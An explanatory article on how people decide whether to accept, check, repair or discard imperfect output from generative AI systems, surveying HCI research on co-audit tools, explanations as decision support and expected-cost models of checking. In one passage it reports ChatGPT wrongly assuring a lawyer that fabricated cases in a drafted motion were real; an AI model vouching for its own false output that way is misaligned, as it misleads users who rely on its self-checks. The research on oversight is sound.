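# How users decide what to do next when an AI system's output is imperfect

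## Working with a model that is sometimes wrong

Generative AI systems write text, code and spreadsheet formulas. Their output is usually right but sometimes wrong, so users have to decide whether to use, check, change or discard it. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how people make that decision and what would help them make it better. Some of them judge an interface by how well it informs the user's next step.

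A spreadsheet user with a table of 600 staff names might ask an AI system for a formula that puts each person's initials in a new column. The formula might run without an error message and produce results that look right in the top rows. Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) describe a similar request in *Co-audit*, a paper from Microsoft Research. The generated program returned initials for some rows but mistakenly returned a missing value for others. A user who looks only at the first screenful of rows may be unable to tell such a faulty formula from a correct one.

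At this point the user can:

- accept the formula and move on
- check it, for instance by scrolling to people who have no middle name
- edit it
- ask again, with the same prompt or a more exact one
- change the intent, having noticed that a staff number would serve better than initials
- do the work by hand
- abandon the tool for this kind of task

These are the user's possible next actions. The formula is the output, meaning whatever a system returns for the user to act on, such as a prediction, a paragraph, a program, or a completed action like a sent email. The intent is what the user wants the output to achieve. It may be vague at the start, and seeing an output may change it. Checking differs from the other actions because the user must still accept the formula, edit it or do something else afterward, though with better information.

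### The prompt-response-audit cycle

Gordon and colleagues describe work with a generative system as a cycle of prompt, response and audit. The user starts with an intent, such as producing a column of initials, and turns it into a prompt. The system generates a response, either directly from the model or with the help of other tools, and often attaches a warning that the response may contain errors. The user then audits the response by comparing it with the intent. There is an objective standard for some intents, such as the initials, while others, such as a good-looking slide, are judged by the user's taste.

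The audit can lead to one or more of three verdicts:

- The response is satisfactory, and the cycle ends for this intent.
- The response contains a mistake. The user repairs it directly or goes round again with a new prompt.
- The intent itself was mistaken. The user revises it, then writes a prompt to match or repairs the response directly.

An ordinary accuracy test cannot show that the user's intent was mistaken, because its question is fixed. In real work, users can revise the question after seeing the output. For example, a formula may do exactly what the user asked, and the user may see only in the finished column that eleven people share the initials J.S., so initials will not work as identifiers.

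A "mistake" here is any part of the response that does not match the user's intent, not just a false statement. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the system to "calculate average monthly sales", and it generates code that divides the sales column by 12. That is correct if each row holds a year's sales and wrong if each row holds a single month's, though the arithmetic is sound either way. Gordon and colleagues distinguish an error in interpreting the intent, like this one, from an error in carrying out the interpretation. The kind of error the user suspects will affect whether a new prompt or a direct repair looks more promising.

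The cycle describes careful work, but a hurried user may skip the audit, and an audit can also reach the wrong verdict. Gordon and colleagues recount the case of a lawyer who had ChatGPT draft a legal motion and then asked it whether the cases in the draft were real. ChatGPT wrongly replied that they were, and after the lawyer filed the motion, the judge imposed a fine. The lawyer had checked the draft, but with an unreliable method. Because auditing is hard and gets harder as responses become more complex, Gordon and colleagues argue for software that helps with it, which they call co-audit tools.

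### Why better models leave the choice in place

Models make fewer factual errors than they used to. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that in real ChatGPT use, 20.6% of responses from the older model GPT-4o contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 4.8% from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported an error.

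Even if models make fewer errors, they still make too many to ignore. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC news over two weeks in February 2026, with web search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate, got 4.4% wrong, and GPT-5 got 15% wrong. Newer models probably do better. But each question came with five answer options, which people seldom supply when they ask a chatbot about the news. When the researchers removed the options from another day's questions, accuracy dropped by 16–17% on average.

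Anthropic (2026), in its June *Economic Index* report, finds that sessions with its model Claude increasingly consist of long tasks for an agent, an AI system that works through many steps with little supervision. The median chat that produces a blog post or article involves 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces a blog post in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contains a single human prompt. People using the agent may therefore have to judge the finished text as a whole, rather than seeing it develop and objecting along the way as they can in a chat.

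Length matters because a long output offers more places for an error. In the persuasion experiment of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), chatbots made 12,681 factual claims over 1,448 conversations, or about nine per conversation. Of these claims, 95.7% scored above 50 for veracity, the study's threshold for accuracy. Yet a quarter of the conversations contained at least one claim that missed the threshold. (About half of the claims that missed it scored exactly 50, so many were borderline cases and not plain falsehoods.)

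A more accurate model can produce a document that is more likely to contain an error if the document makes more claims. If each of nine claims has a 95.7% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all nine are right is 0.957⁹, or about 67%. If a better model gets 99% of its claims right but writes a report with 100 of them, the chance that the report has no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. These chances would be higher if errors clustered in the same documents, as they may have in the experiment, where 75% of conversations had no errors instead of the 67% expected if errors were independent.

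Longer tasks are also harder for the model, and their results take more effort to check. Anthropic's January *Economic Index* report (2026) found that, by Claude's own assessment, it succeeds at most of what people ask of it, but less often on tasks that would take a human longer. A person can usually judge a generated image at a glance, as Gordon and colleagues note, but may find it hard to tell whether several hundred lines of data-analysis code are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says it is important for users to supervise the model's work as a coding agent, particularly over long runs.

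When a model improves and its tasks stay the same size, errors become rarer and each check is less likely to find one, which is a good reason to check less. But if the tasks also grow, each output may contain at least as many errors as before, and a user who checks less because the model has improved may miss more of them.

### Terms and symbols

Decision support is information or software that helps a person choose between actions without making the choice for them. A list of the rows where the formula returned nothing would be decision support for the spreadsheet user, because it shows where to look and what to fix. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes helps much less, because it is the same whether the formula is good or bad.

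Interactive machine learning builds systems whose users shape a model by correcting it. Someone who marks an email as junk gives the spam filter a new example to learn from, and the filter changes how it sorts similar messages. Users can therefore improve the model by correcting its errors. Gordon and colleagues point out that most of today's generative tools don't allow this, because a prompt steers one output but doesn't let the user help build the model. Users therefore have to deal with each output individually.

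The expected cost of an action is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing an hour has an expected cost of six minutes. The value of a piece of information is how much it lowers the expected cost of the choice it informs. A weather forecast that could not change anyone's plans has no value in this sense, however accurate it is.

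Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of outputs that are right. If a system marks a hundred answers "90% sure" and about ninety of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. The same test applies to people. A user who feels certain of every formula but gets only about four in five right is overconfident. A confidence signal is anything the system shows about how likely its output is to be right, such as a percentage or a highlighted number. These signals may not be reliable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that most scoreboards rank models by accuracy, which favours guessing over admitting uncertainty.

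Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its output, and a user can have one without the other. For example, someone who distrusts a formula may still paste it in to meet a deadline. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Only 11% found the results of generative AI very trustworthy, but 63% used it at least rarely. Of those who answered a question about checking, roughly three quarters said they check the output at least some of the time. These figures are self-reported and do not show which outputs people check or how well.

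Users overrely on a model when they rely on its outputs more than the best available policy would, and underrely when they rely on them less. For example, a payroll clerk who pastes in every generated formula without reading it is probably overrelying, while one who recalculates every correct total by hand every month is probably underrelying.

Six quantities describe the user's situation, and together they determine what each next action can be expected to cost.

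| Symbol | Meaning | In the initials example |
|---|---|---|
| p | probability that the output is right for the user's intent | the chance that the formula gives the right initials in every row |
| L | loss from error: the cost of using a wrong output | the time it takes to reprint faulty name badges and apologise |
| c | checking cost: the time and effort of one check | the time it takes to look through a sample of rows |
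| d | detection rate: the probability that a check finds an error that is there | the chance that the sample includes a faulty row and the user notices it |
| r | repair cost: the cost of putting right an error that the user has found | the time it takes to fix the formula |
| m | manual cost: the cost of doing the task without the system | the time it takes to type the initials or write the formula unaided |

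Expressing L, c, r and m in minutes makes them comparable. The probabilities p and d range from 0 to 1.

A published accuracy score is at best a starting point for estimating p, which applies to one output and one intent. Accuracy can depend heavily on the request. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots that answered 88–96% of well-formed questions correctly fell to between 19% and 70% when a question contained a subtle false premise, such as a user might introduce by misremembering a news story. Whether an answer is correct can also depend on who is asking. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested leading chatbots for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, so an answer could be right for a reader in England but wrong for one in Scotland.

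Checks that take longer usually catch more errors. A glance at the top of the table takes seconds and will miss a fault in row 412, while a row-by-row comparison takes far longer and misses little. But the lawyer's question to ChatGPT was quick and, as it turned out, a poor way to detect errors, and spending longer on the same question might not have helped. A better check often needs a different source of evidence.

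L depends on what the user does with the output. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a formula error that is relatively harmless in an exploratory analysis with no further use, but catastrophic when a critical business decision depends on the result. The formula, its error and the chance of finding it can be identical in both cases. The user often knows which case applies, but a system with access only to the spreadsheet may have no way to determine it.

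## The claim that an AI interface should support the user's next decision

A user who finds a mistake in a formula still has to choose between editing it, rewording the prompt and giving up on the tool. Gordon and colleagues argue that software should help with this choice as well as with finding the mistake. They take the idea from interactive machine learning, where they say researchers commonly treat the interface as decision support. In this view, an interface, including any explanation in it, should give users the information they need to choose their next step.

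According to this claim, designers should judge an interface by how much it improves the user's choice of next action. By this standard, a red outline around one doubtful cell may be better than an accurate, detailed explanation if users would have done the same thing without the explanation.

### Origins in interactive machine learning

Computer scientists were building programs with explanations long before generative AI. Stumpf (2024), in *Transparency and Explainable AI (XAI)*, gives an example from MYCIN, an early expert system for diagnosing infections. MYCIN asks whether meningitis is a hospital-acquired illness, and the doctor types "why?". It replies that the answer will help determine which organisms might be causing the infection, then lists what it has already established. The doctor can then judge whether the program's reasoning seems sound so far before answering.

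In 2009 Brian Lim and Anind Dey listed what users might want to know about a system, and Stumpf (2022) reproduces the list in a lecture. Users might ask what the system did, why it did that, why it did not do something else, and what it would do if circumstances changed. They might also ask how to get the system to do what they want in the current situation, which is directly about their next action.

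Interactive machine learning made that last question central, because its users were training the model themselves. *Labelling* (2022), a set of University of Cambridge course notes, describes Crayons, a 2003 program whose users taught a model to pick out part of an image, such as a hand, by painting over examples. The model's current guess appeared as a translucent layer on the same image, so users could see where it was wrong and paint there next. The notes describe this as a general pattern in such systems, which show users the model's output in a form that suggests which correction would be useful.

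Advait Sarkar, now a researcher at Microsoft, worked on similar tools as a doctoral student at Cambridge. In *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets*, Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues (2015) coloured rows red where a model had low confidence, to help users pick the next training examples. Sarkar later cited this paper and the 2016 thesis, *Interactive analytical modelling*, in support of the view that an AI interface should help users decide what to do next. In a summary of the theory behind the thesis, Sarkar describes using AI as a kind of programming, in which a person specifies how a system should behave but cannot see inside it. If that is right, the user of an AI system is in much the same position as a programmer whose code doesn't work, and needs to know what to change.

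It is less clear how widely researchers held this view. Gordon and colleagues cite two works for it, a 2017 review by Ingrid Nunes and Dietmar Jannach of explanations in decision-support and recommender systems, and Sarkar's *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022). Sarkar's paper is mainly about whether explanations can keep up with growing models, but it includes the idea. Neurologists who used an AI system to help assess multiple sclerosis wanted to know how its predictions could fit into their diagnosis, much as they learn the strengths and quirks of MRI scans. Sarkar writes that explanations of single predictions help people calibrate their use of a model as one instrument among several. Dudley and Kristensson reviewed interfaces for interactive machine learning and found that the field lacked consolidated design principles. Many designers probably thought in terms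 of decision support out of habit rather than from an agreed theory.

The move to generative AI also changed what users can do next. Someone training a spreadsheet model could see that a bad guess came from three poorly matched rows, and add better ones. Knowing how the model worked helped that person decide what to do. The same kind of knowledge may be of little use to someone who asks a chatbot for a formula, because they cannot retrain the chatbot.

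### Why information has to earn its place

The argument for the claim begins with the resources and effort that explanations require. In the 2022 paper, Sarkar points out that programmers have to spend time developing them and that computers use storage and energy to produce them. Because cloud services usually charge by the amount of computation, explanations also cost money, which some users may not have. Sarkar also cites interviews and diary studies of media recommenders and search autocompletion, in which people rarely wanted explanations in daily use and the effort of reading one could outweigh the benefit.

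Longer explanations don't solve the problem, because too much information overwhelms the reader. An explanation of a large model therefore has to leave out more than an explanation of a small one. Only a full list of the model's parameters and activations (its internal numerical states) would keep every detail, and nobody could use it.

Sarkar also argues that a model can be useful without being correct or explained. Astronomers predicted the movements of the planets accurately for centuries with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Their explanation of why it worked was satisfying but false. Sarkar's more ordinary example is a program that fixes spelling errors but doesn't recognise technical jargon. Its user can correct the jargon by hand, and may not care that the program gets it wrong.

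If explanations have downsides and people can often manage without them, an explanation needs some benefit to justify it. For a person about to act on an output, the obvious benefit is a better action. An explanation may also satisfy a reader's curiosity, or teach them enough about one formula to write the next one unaided. Sarkar's 2022 paper accepts that the downsides of omitting explanations may outweigh those of providing them, and calls explanations key where errors have serious consequences. But Sarkar expects most uses of AI to be mundane and low in stakes.

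### Explaining the formula or explaining the model

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, reduces the user's needs to three questions: whether the output is right, how to fix it if it is wrong, and whether to trust it. The first concerns p, the probability that the output is right, and the second relates to r, the cost of repairing it. The third overlaps with the first but could also concern whether to keep using the tool for this kind of work.

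Sarkar gives the example of a system that writes spreadsheet formulas from requests in ordinary language. Sarkar argues that explaining what the formula does matters far more to users than explaining the language model that produced it. Sarkar calls the second type, which represents how a model actually arrived at its output, "mechanismal explanations".

Suppose the formula for staff initials takes the first letter of each of the first three words in a name, and returns nothing if the name has fewer than three words. A user who reads this description will probably think immediately of colleagues with no middle name, and so have a reason to doubt the formula. The description makes the formula easier to check, because the user knows which rows to look at, and easier to repair, because the user knows what to ask for in a new prompt.

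A mechanistic explanation might instead highlight the words in the prompt that most influenced the model, such as "initials" and "column". It could be completely accurate about how the model works and still leave the user with no idea whether row 412 is right. It could still help if, for example, it showed that the word "surname" had almost no influence, because the user might then stress that word in the next prompt. Sarkar's comparison rests on an example, not an experiment, but it is plausible for this task because most of the user's choices depend on what the formula does.

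People explain their own behaviour in a similar way. If an employee arrives late and says that the bus was cancelled, the manager can decide whether to excuse the lateness without knowing what happened in the employee's brain.

The explanation of the formula has to be true, and a language model's own account of its work may not be. A separate program that translates formulas into plain English by fixed rules would be a safer source.

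### Matching explanations to actions

Mansi and Riedl (2023) take a similar position in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* They observe that designers tend to sort and evaluate explanations by technical method, although the point of explaining is to let people act. They selected 30 survey papers on explainable AI for close reading, kept 11, and drew from those ten categories of information that an explanation can contain. For each category, they listed what a user could do in response.

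They count three kinds of response:

- a change in what the user understands or believes, including a decision to go on using the system
- an interaction with the explanation itself, such as clicking a button for more detail
- an action outside the system, such as asking another person for help or ceasing to use it

Mansi and Riedl found only seven distinct ways for users to interact with explanations and six distinct external actions they could take. Almost every paper mentioned explanations of how the model works, but only about half mentioned information about how well it performs, which a user deciding whether to accept an output would often want first. At most two papers gave examples of explanations about who is responsible for the model. Their map of the literature records what researchers have written about, so it cannot show whether users took these actions or benefited from them.

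A milder version of the idea appears in *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis*, guidance for intelligence analysts from CREST, a British centre for security research. It recommends that explanations be actionable "where necessary", which allows for explanations with some other purpose.

### Defining the decision first

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) make the strictest demand, that anyone who proposes an explanation method should first define a decision it is supposed to improve. The definition should specify the available actions, the possible states of the world, a score for each action in each state, and the probability of each state before any further information arrives.

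In one of their examples, a physician is deciding whether to carry out a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. The physician should then carry out the biopsy only if the probability of disease is above 50%.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. With no other information, the best policy is to perform no biopsies, for an average score of 0.5. Now suppose a scan divides patients into two equal groups, with a 70% chance of disease in one and 10% in the other. Biopsies for the first group score 0.7 on average, and the second group still scores 0.5 without them, so the average rises to 0.6 and the scan is worth 0.1. If the chances were instead 45% and 35%, the physician would know more about each patient but would still perform no biopsies, so the scan would be worth nothing for this decision.

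Guo and colleagues use this method to define three values. The theoretic value is the most an ideal decision-maker could gain by using everything known about each case instead of the overall odds alone. They estimated it from hospital records and chest X-rays for a biopsy decision at about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score without that information. The human-complementary value is the part of that possible gain that people do not achieve unaided. The behavioural value is how much an explanation changes people's actual results, which researchers can measure in a randomised experiment.

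They also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has all the facts of a case and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. The explanation only reworks information this person has already used perfectly. Explanations help real people because people read slowly and miss things, so a designer needs some idea of what users are missing.

In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman complains that many papers on explanation never say what task the explanation is meant to help with. Researchers check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, or whether people find it intuitive, but don't specify what anyone would do with it. When an experiment then finds no benefit, it is hard to tell whether the explanation was poor or the task left no room for it to help. Such findings are common. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis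 of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. The analysis found no significant improvement from the explanations.

### People who are owed reasons

The decision-support view seems to leave out people who are affected by an output but have no decision to make. A bank that refuses a loan may owe the applicant its reasons, whatever the applicant does with them. Recital 71 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation describes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" for people subject to fully automated decisions with legal effects. Sarkar considers the recital bold as a principle but weak and underspecified. A reader who commented on Hullman's post argued more broadly that subjecting people to a black box imposes a set of values on them and is at least a minor failure of respect.

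Often, though, the affected person does have a decision to make. Hullman's list of decision-makers includes a rejected loan applicant wondering whether it is worth changing something and applying again. A useful explanation identifies what that applicant could change or contest. A table of model weights might technically satisfy a right to explanation without helping with either. Sarkar cites legal scholars who similarly worry that even accurate disclosure of data and weights may not be enough to reveal bias. In these cases, the decision-support standard requires better reasons than a right to explanation alone would.

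Some people affected by an AI system's output have no decision left to make. The family of a patient who died after an automated triage decision may deserve an account of it, even though nothing they do can change the outcome. The best reply to this objection is to limit the claim to interfaces for people who have to act on an output. The duty to give reasons to others has a separate moral basis. A hospital may need to both support decisions and give reasons, using different documents for each.

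The same commenter raised a harder case, in which an explanation changes what the person wants. An AI adviser correctly predicts that a student is likely to regret majoring in physics, and explains that the department mistreats women. Some students might then enrol out of indignation, and would do worse on the adviser's measure of regret. Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover decision problems that researchers have specified wrongly. A user's next action can be to change their intent, so the explanation has still informed a choice, but an experiment that scored only regret would count it as harmful.

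### Developers who need to know how the model works

An engineer who has to make a model safer or more accurate needs to understand its mechanisms, not just look at a few of its outputs. This doesn't contradict the claim that an interface should support the user's next decision, because developers also make decisions, such as whether to retrain a model, remove some of its training data or hold back a release.

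Guo and colleagues treat one such investigation as a decision problem. They trained two small language models on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. An auditor had to say whether a given model had seen the toxic ones. As evidence, the auditor received between one and five features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into pieces that people may be able to interpret. In principle, three features provided nearly all the useful information. The auditor's accuracy didn't improve at all with one feature, and rose by only four percentage points with five. The evidence was there, but the auditor made little use of it. (The auditor was itself a language model standing in for a person, so human developers might do better or worse.)

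Unlike the audit, much research starts without a clear question. For years, the image collection ImageNet contained racist and misogynist labels that the many researchers using it had overlooked. According to Sarkar, the labels came to light only when other researchers studied the collection itself, and many have since been removed. Nobody could have specified the decision to remove them before knowing they existed. A defender of the decision-support view can correctly reply that exploration is useful for later decisions, but this gives no way to estimate in advance how useful it will be. Requiring researchers to define the decision first is therefore too strict for exploratory work.

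### Whether the claim could turn out to be wrong

A theory may explain nothing if it can describe any behaviour as a decision. Mansi and Riedl count a change of belief as an action, so by their definition any explanation that a user understands has led to an action. Guo and colleagues can treat any use of an explanation as a decision problem, provided that there is a true answer and the person doesn't yet know it. With definitions this broad, it is hard to imagine a finding that would count against the view.

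Researchers can answer this objection by specifying the user actions and the measure of success before looking at the results. Experiments can refute the assumption that users' choices respond to information and to the time and effort each option takes, though not the standard for judging interfaces that rests on it. Two predictions follow from this assumption.

**Information that doesn't change what users do should not improve their results.** Taken literally, this is almost certain to be true, because a user who does the same things with the same output will get the same result. Researchers can make it a testable prediction by first establishing that some information can add little to people's choices, then measuring whether results improve anyway.

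Guo and colleagues applied this reasoning to two earlier experiments in which an AI system helped people classify reviews. In the first, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations offered almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, so the framework would have predicted little benefit. Across four kinds of explanation and two sets of reviews, the average effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. In the second, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, which they did poorly on their own. The explanations offered more useful new information in this experiment, and accuracy rose by seven to ten percentage points.

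This pattern fits the prediction, but Guo and colleagues derived that prediction after the results were known. They also allow that an explanation can help people get more out of the review itself, which gives them some room to explain away a surprising result. A stronger test would publish the prediction before the results are known. A ten-point gain on the product reviews would then be a serious problem for the framework.

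In the hotel review study, highlighting words at random raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, although random highlights contain no information about whether a review is honest. The highlights may have made people read more closely or follow the AI system's prediction more often. Either way, people acted differently, which is consistent with the claim's prediction. But a designer who saw only the improvement might have concluded that the highlights were informative.

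**Users should check more often when checking is faster.** Suppose that checking a formula would save a user six minutes on average by catching errors. The check is worth doing if it takes two minutes, but not if it takes ten. If a new tool cuts the time from ten minutes to two and nothing else changes, users who weigh the time a check takes against the time it saves should check more often.

An experimenter could test whether effort keeps users from checking the output by giving half of a group of spreadsheet users a button that lists every row where a formula returned nothing, then counting how often each half checks. The other half should see an equally prominent prompt to check, but no button, because the button might also work as a reminder. The experimenter would have to exclude users who already check everything, since they can't check more often. If the remaining users checked no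 more often with the button than without it, habit or general trust in the tool would explain their behaviour better than the effort of checking.

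## Choosing between accepting, checking and doing the work by hand

Whether a faster check makes people check more often depends on how they weigh the time it takes against the time it may save. In a simple version of the choice, the user can accept an output unchecked, check it and repair any error they find, or do the work by hand. For this version, the six quantities p, L, c, d, r and m are enough to work out whether a faster check leads to more checking.

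### The expected cost of each action

Suppose the user needs the staff initials for a batch of name badges. The AI system's formula has a 90% chance of being right (p = 0.9). If it is wrong and nobody notices, reprinting the badges will take an hour (L = 60). Checking a sample of rows takes three minutes (c = 3) and has an 80% chance of revealing an error if there is one (d = 0.8). Fixing the formula would then take ten minutes (r = 10). Producing the initials without the system would take 20 minutes (m = 20).

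Accepting the formula costs nothing if it is right and L if it is wrong:

accept = (1 − p)L = 0.1 × 60 = **6 minutes**

Checking always costs c. If the formula is wrong, the user either finds the error and pays r to repair it, or misses it and pays L:

check = c + (1 − p)[dr + (1 − d)L] = 3 + 0.1 × (8 + 12) = **5 minutes**

Doing the work by hand costs m, or **20 minutes**.

Checking is therefore the best choice, but by only a minute per formula on average. Over 100 such formulas, the user would find nothing 92 times and lose three minutes each time, or 276 minutes in total. The other eight times, the user would spend 13 minutes on checking and repair instead of an hour on reprinting, saving 47 minutes each time, or 376 in total. A user who remembers mostly the 92 fruitless checks might conclude that checking is a waste of time.

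Comparing the first two formulas gives a general rule. Checking beats accepting when

c < (1 − p)d(L − r)

On the right, (1 − p)d is the probability that the check finds an error, and L − r is the amount saved by finding it. Their product is the value of the information from the check, before subtracting the time the check takes. In the example this value is four minutes, so the check is worth doing if it takes less than that.

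The rule also shows when a check is not worth doing. If the sample of rows revealed only half of all errors, the check's value would fall to 2.5 minutes, less than the three minutes it takes. A check that almost never finds errors, like the lawyer's question to ChatGPT, is worth almost nothing however high the stakes. Checking is also pointless if fixing the error would be as much trouble as leaving it, as with a misspelling in a private note.

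### How accuracy and stakes change the best choice

With the other numbers fixed, accepting becomes the best choice once p exceeds 1 − c/[d(L − r)], which is 0.925 in the example. At 95% accuracy, a user loses an average of three minutes by accepting and four by checking. A user who keeps checking every formula after accuracy rises to that level therefore wastes a little time.

Now suppose an undetected error would waste ten hours instead of one (L = 600). Even if the formula has a 99% chance of being right, the user loses an average of six minutes by accepting it and about 4.3 by checking it. Accepting is better only when p is above about 0.994.

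| Best action | If an error costs 60 minutes | If an error costs 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work by hand | p below 0.15 | p below 0.87 |
| Check, then repair if necessary | p from 0.15 to 0.925 | p from 0.87 to 0.994 |
| Accept unchecked | p above 0.925 | p above 0.994 |

Higher stakes favor manual work as well as checking, because the three-minute check misses one error in five. A more thorough check might be better than either. Suppose the user could find every error by spending eight minutes comparing all the rows. At p = 0.9, this would take nine minutes on average, including repairs. The quick check would average five minutes if the user loses an hour to each missed error, but about 16 minutes if the user loses ten hours.

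An accuracy figure alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to check. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and its user responds by giving it work with ten times as much at stake, accepting its output still loses the user six minutes on average. The benefit of the three-minute check rises slightly, from 1 minute to 1.7.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas do not account for false alarms. A user may see blank cells, suspect a fault, and spend time discovering that those rows were blank in the original table. If this happened with one in ten correct formulas and wasted ten minutes each time, it would add 0.9 minutes to the average time for checking. Checking would then take 5.9 minutes on average and accepting 6, so the choice would hardly matter.

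There are several other simplifications:

- An output is either right or wrong, and every error costs the same. Real errors vary, and a quick check may catch the obvious ones but miss the expensive ones.
- Every repair succeeds. Repeated attempts can make r much larger.
- Manual work contains no errors. If the user would make an hour-long mistake 5% of the time, the cost of working by hand rises from 20 minutes to 23.
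- Only the average matters. Someone with an hour left before an event may reasonably pay for a check that loses time on average, because a reprint would be a disaster.
- The output already exists. Someone who hasn't yet written a prompt should add the time for prompting and waiting to the cost of both accepting and checking.

The formulas can include most of these, but then there are more quantities to estimate. The simple version makes it easier to see which quantity would have to change for a different action to be best.

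### Earlier models of the same choice

Researchers applied this kind of calculation to interfaces long before generative AI. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used it to decide when software should act on a guess about what its user wants. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, scanned each email a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule an appointment. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

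Horvitz assigns a value to the system acting and to it not acting, both when the user has a given goal and when they don't. The system should choose the option with the higher average value, so it should act when the probability that the user has the goal is above some threshold. For example, if filling in an appointment saves 12 seconds when the user wants one and wastes 12 seconds when they don't, the system should act if the probability that they want one is above 50%.

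Asking the user adds a middle option. Suppose a question wastes only two seconds if the user does not want an appointment, but reduces the saving to eight seconds if they do. The system should now do nothing when the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and about 71%, and act when it is higher. Checking is a similar middle option for a user with a doubtful formula, since it takes a little time and protects against a larger loss. The uncertainty in this case is about the system's output rather than the user's intent, as it was in LookOut.

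LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly, without putting a value on each outcome. Horvitz points out that thresholds chosen this way still imply such values. For example, if the badge maker checks only when less than 95% sure, and c, d and r are as before, they are behaving as if an error would lose them 85 minutes.

LookOut also made its mistakes less disruptive. If it couldn't identify the day and time of a meeting, it showed the user the most relevant week of the calendar and left the rest to them. A generative system could similarly return a partial answer that it is more likely to get right.

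Blackwell's attention investment model, presented in *First Steps in Programming* (2002), weighs a user's options in units of attention, meaning concentration sustained over time. Writing a program, or even a search-and-replace command, takes attention now and may save more later, but a bug, for instance, could prevent that saving. People who stay up late to press "record" on a video recorder may be choosing sensibly if they doubt they can program it correctly.

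In Blackwell's simulation of the model, a user has to correct a repeated spelling error in a document. Correcting each instance by hand is slow but safe, while search and replace is quick but may change the wrong words. The simulated user first gathers evidence, for example by glancing at the scrollbar to see how long the document is, and then picks the strategy with the better expected return. Prompting an AI system also takes effort up front that may save work later, so a user might type three sets of initials by hand but write a prompt to produce 600.

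Blackwell reports that the simulation reproduces a range of observed behaviour through differences in past experience, without assuming that some people are incapable of programming. The simulation covers only one small task, so it shows that the model can work in detail but not that it predicts behaviour generally.

### Why the most accurate system may not be the best to work with

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, study a user with two options, accepting a recommendation or solving the task unaided. A correct decision earns one point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving the task costs λ points of effort, and the person gets it right with probability a. The user should accept if the system's confidence is at least

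a − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who never errs (a = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. This threshold comes from the same comparison between accepting and manual work, expressed in different units. In the badge example, a user who could not check the formula would accept it if p were above 1 − m/L, or 67%.

When users will do a task by hand anyway, the system's accuracy on that task does not affect the result. It can therefore be worth giving up accuracy on those tasks to improve it on tasks where users accept the system's recommendation.

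The same can happen when the user is able to check. Suppose one system gets 90% of formulas right, with errors spread evenly across all kinds. The badge maker's best policy is to check every formula, at five minutes each. Another system gets 88% right, but its errors are concentrated in formulas with dates. It is right 99% of the time on the four-fifths of requests without dates and 44% of the time on the rest. A user who knows this can accept the first group and check the second, at an average of about 3.3 minutes each. The less accurate system is better for this user because its mistakes are easier to anticipate. It would be slightly worse than the first system for a user who didn't know about the dates.

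Bansal and colleagues tested the idea by training some classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) for accuracy and others for the expected score of the person and system together. On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier trained for the joint score was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than one trained for accuracy, but the expected joint score rose from 0.52 to above 0.6.

The expected score depends on the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its answers. When Bansal and colleagues instead counted right and wrong decisions, training for the joint score made results worse on all four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The argument that accuracy isn't everything still holds, but this training method didn't reliably produce a classifier that worked better with a user. The experiments also simulated the user, who always followed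 the threshold exactly, so results with real people might be better or worse.

Using an AI system can also produce a worse result than working alone. On one of the lending datasets, the most accurate simple classifier was right 73% of the time, but the expected joint score was 0.487, compared with 0.5 for a perfectly accurate person working alone under the same scoring. The classifier was sometimes confident and wrong, and the simulated user accepted those recommendations.

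### How long programmers spent checking

The user in the badge example has a convenient three-minute check. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, to find out how much time people spend on AI suggestions. The programmers worked on a set task for about 12 minutes on average, then watched their recordings and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or verifying one.

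Checking suggestions took the most time, at 22.4% of the average session, while writing new code took about 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and all activities specific to Copilot, including writing prompts and waiting, took just over half.

This doesn't show that Copilot slowed the programmers down, because the study had no group working without it. A programmer who spends a third of a session on suggestions might otherwise have spent even longer typing. Most of the participants had also never used Copilot before, and might have become faster with practice.

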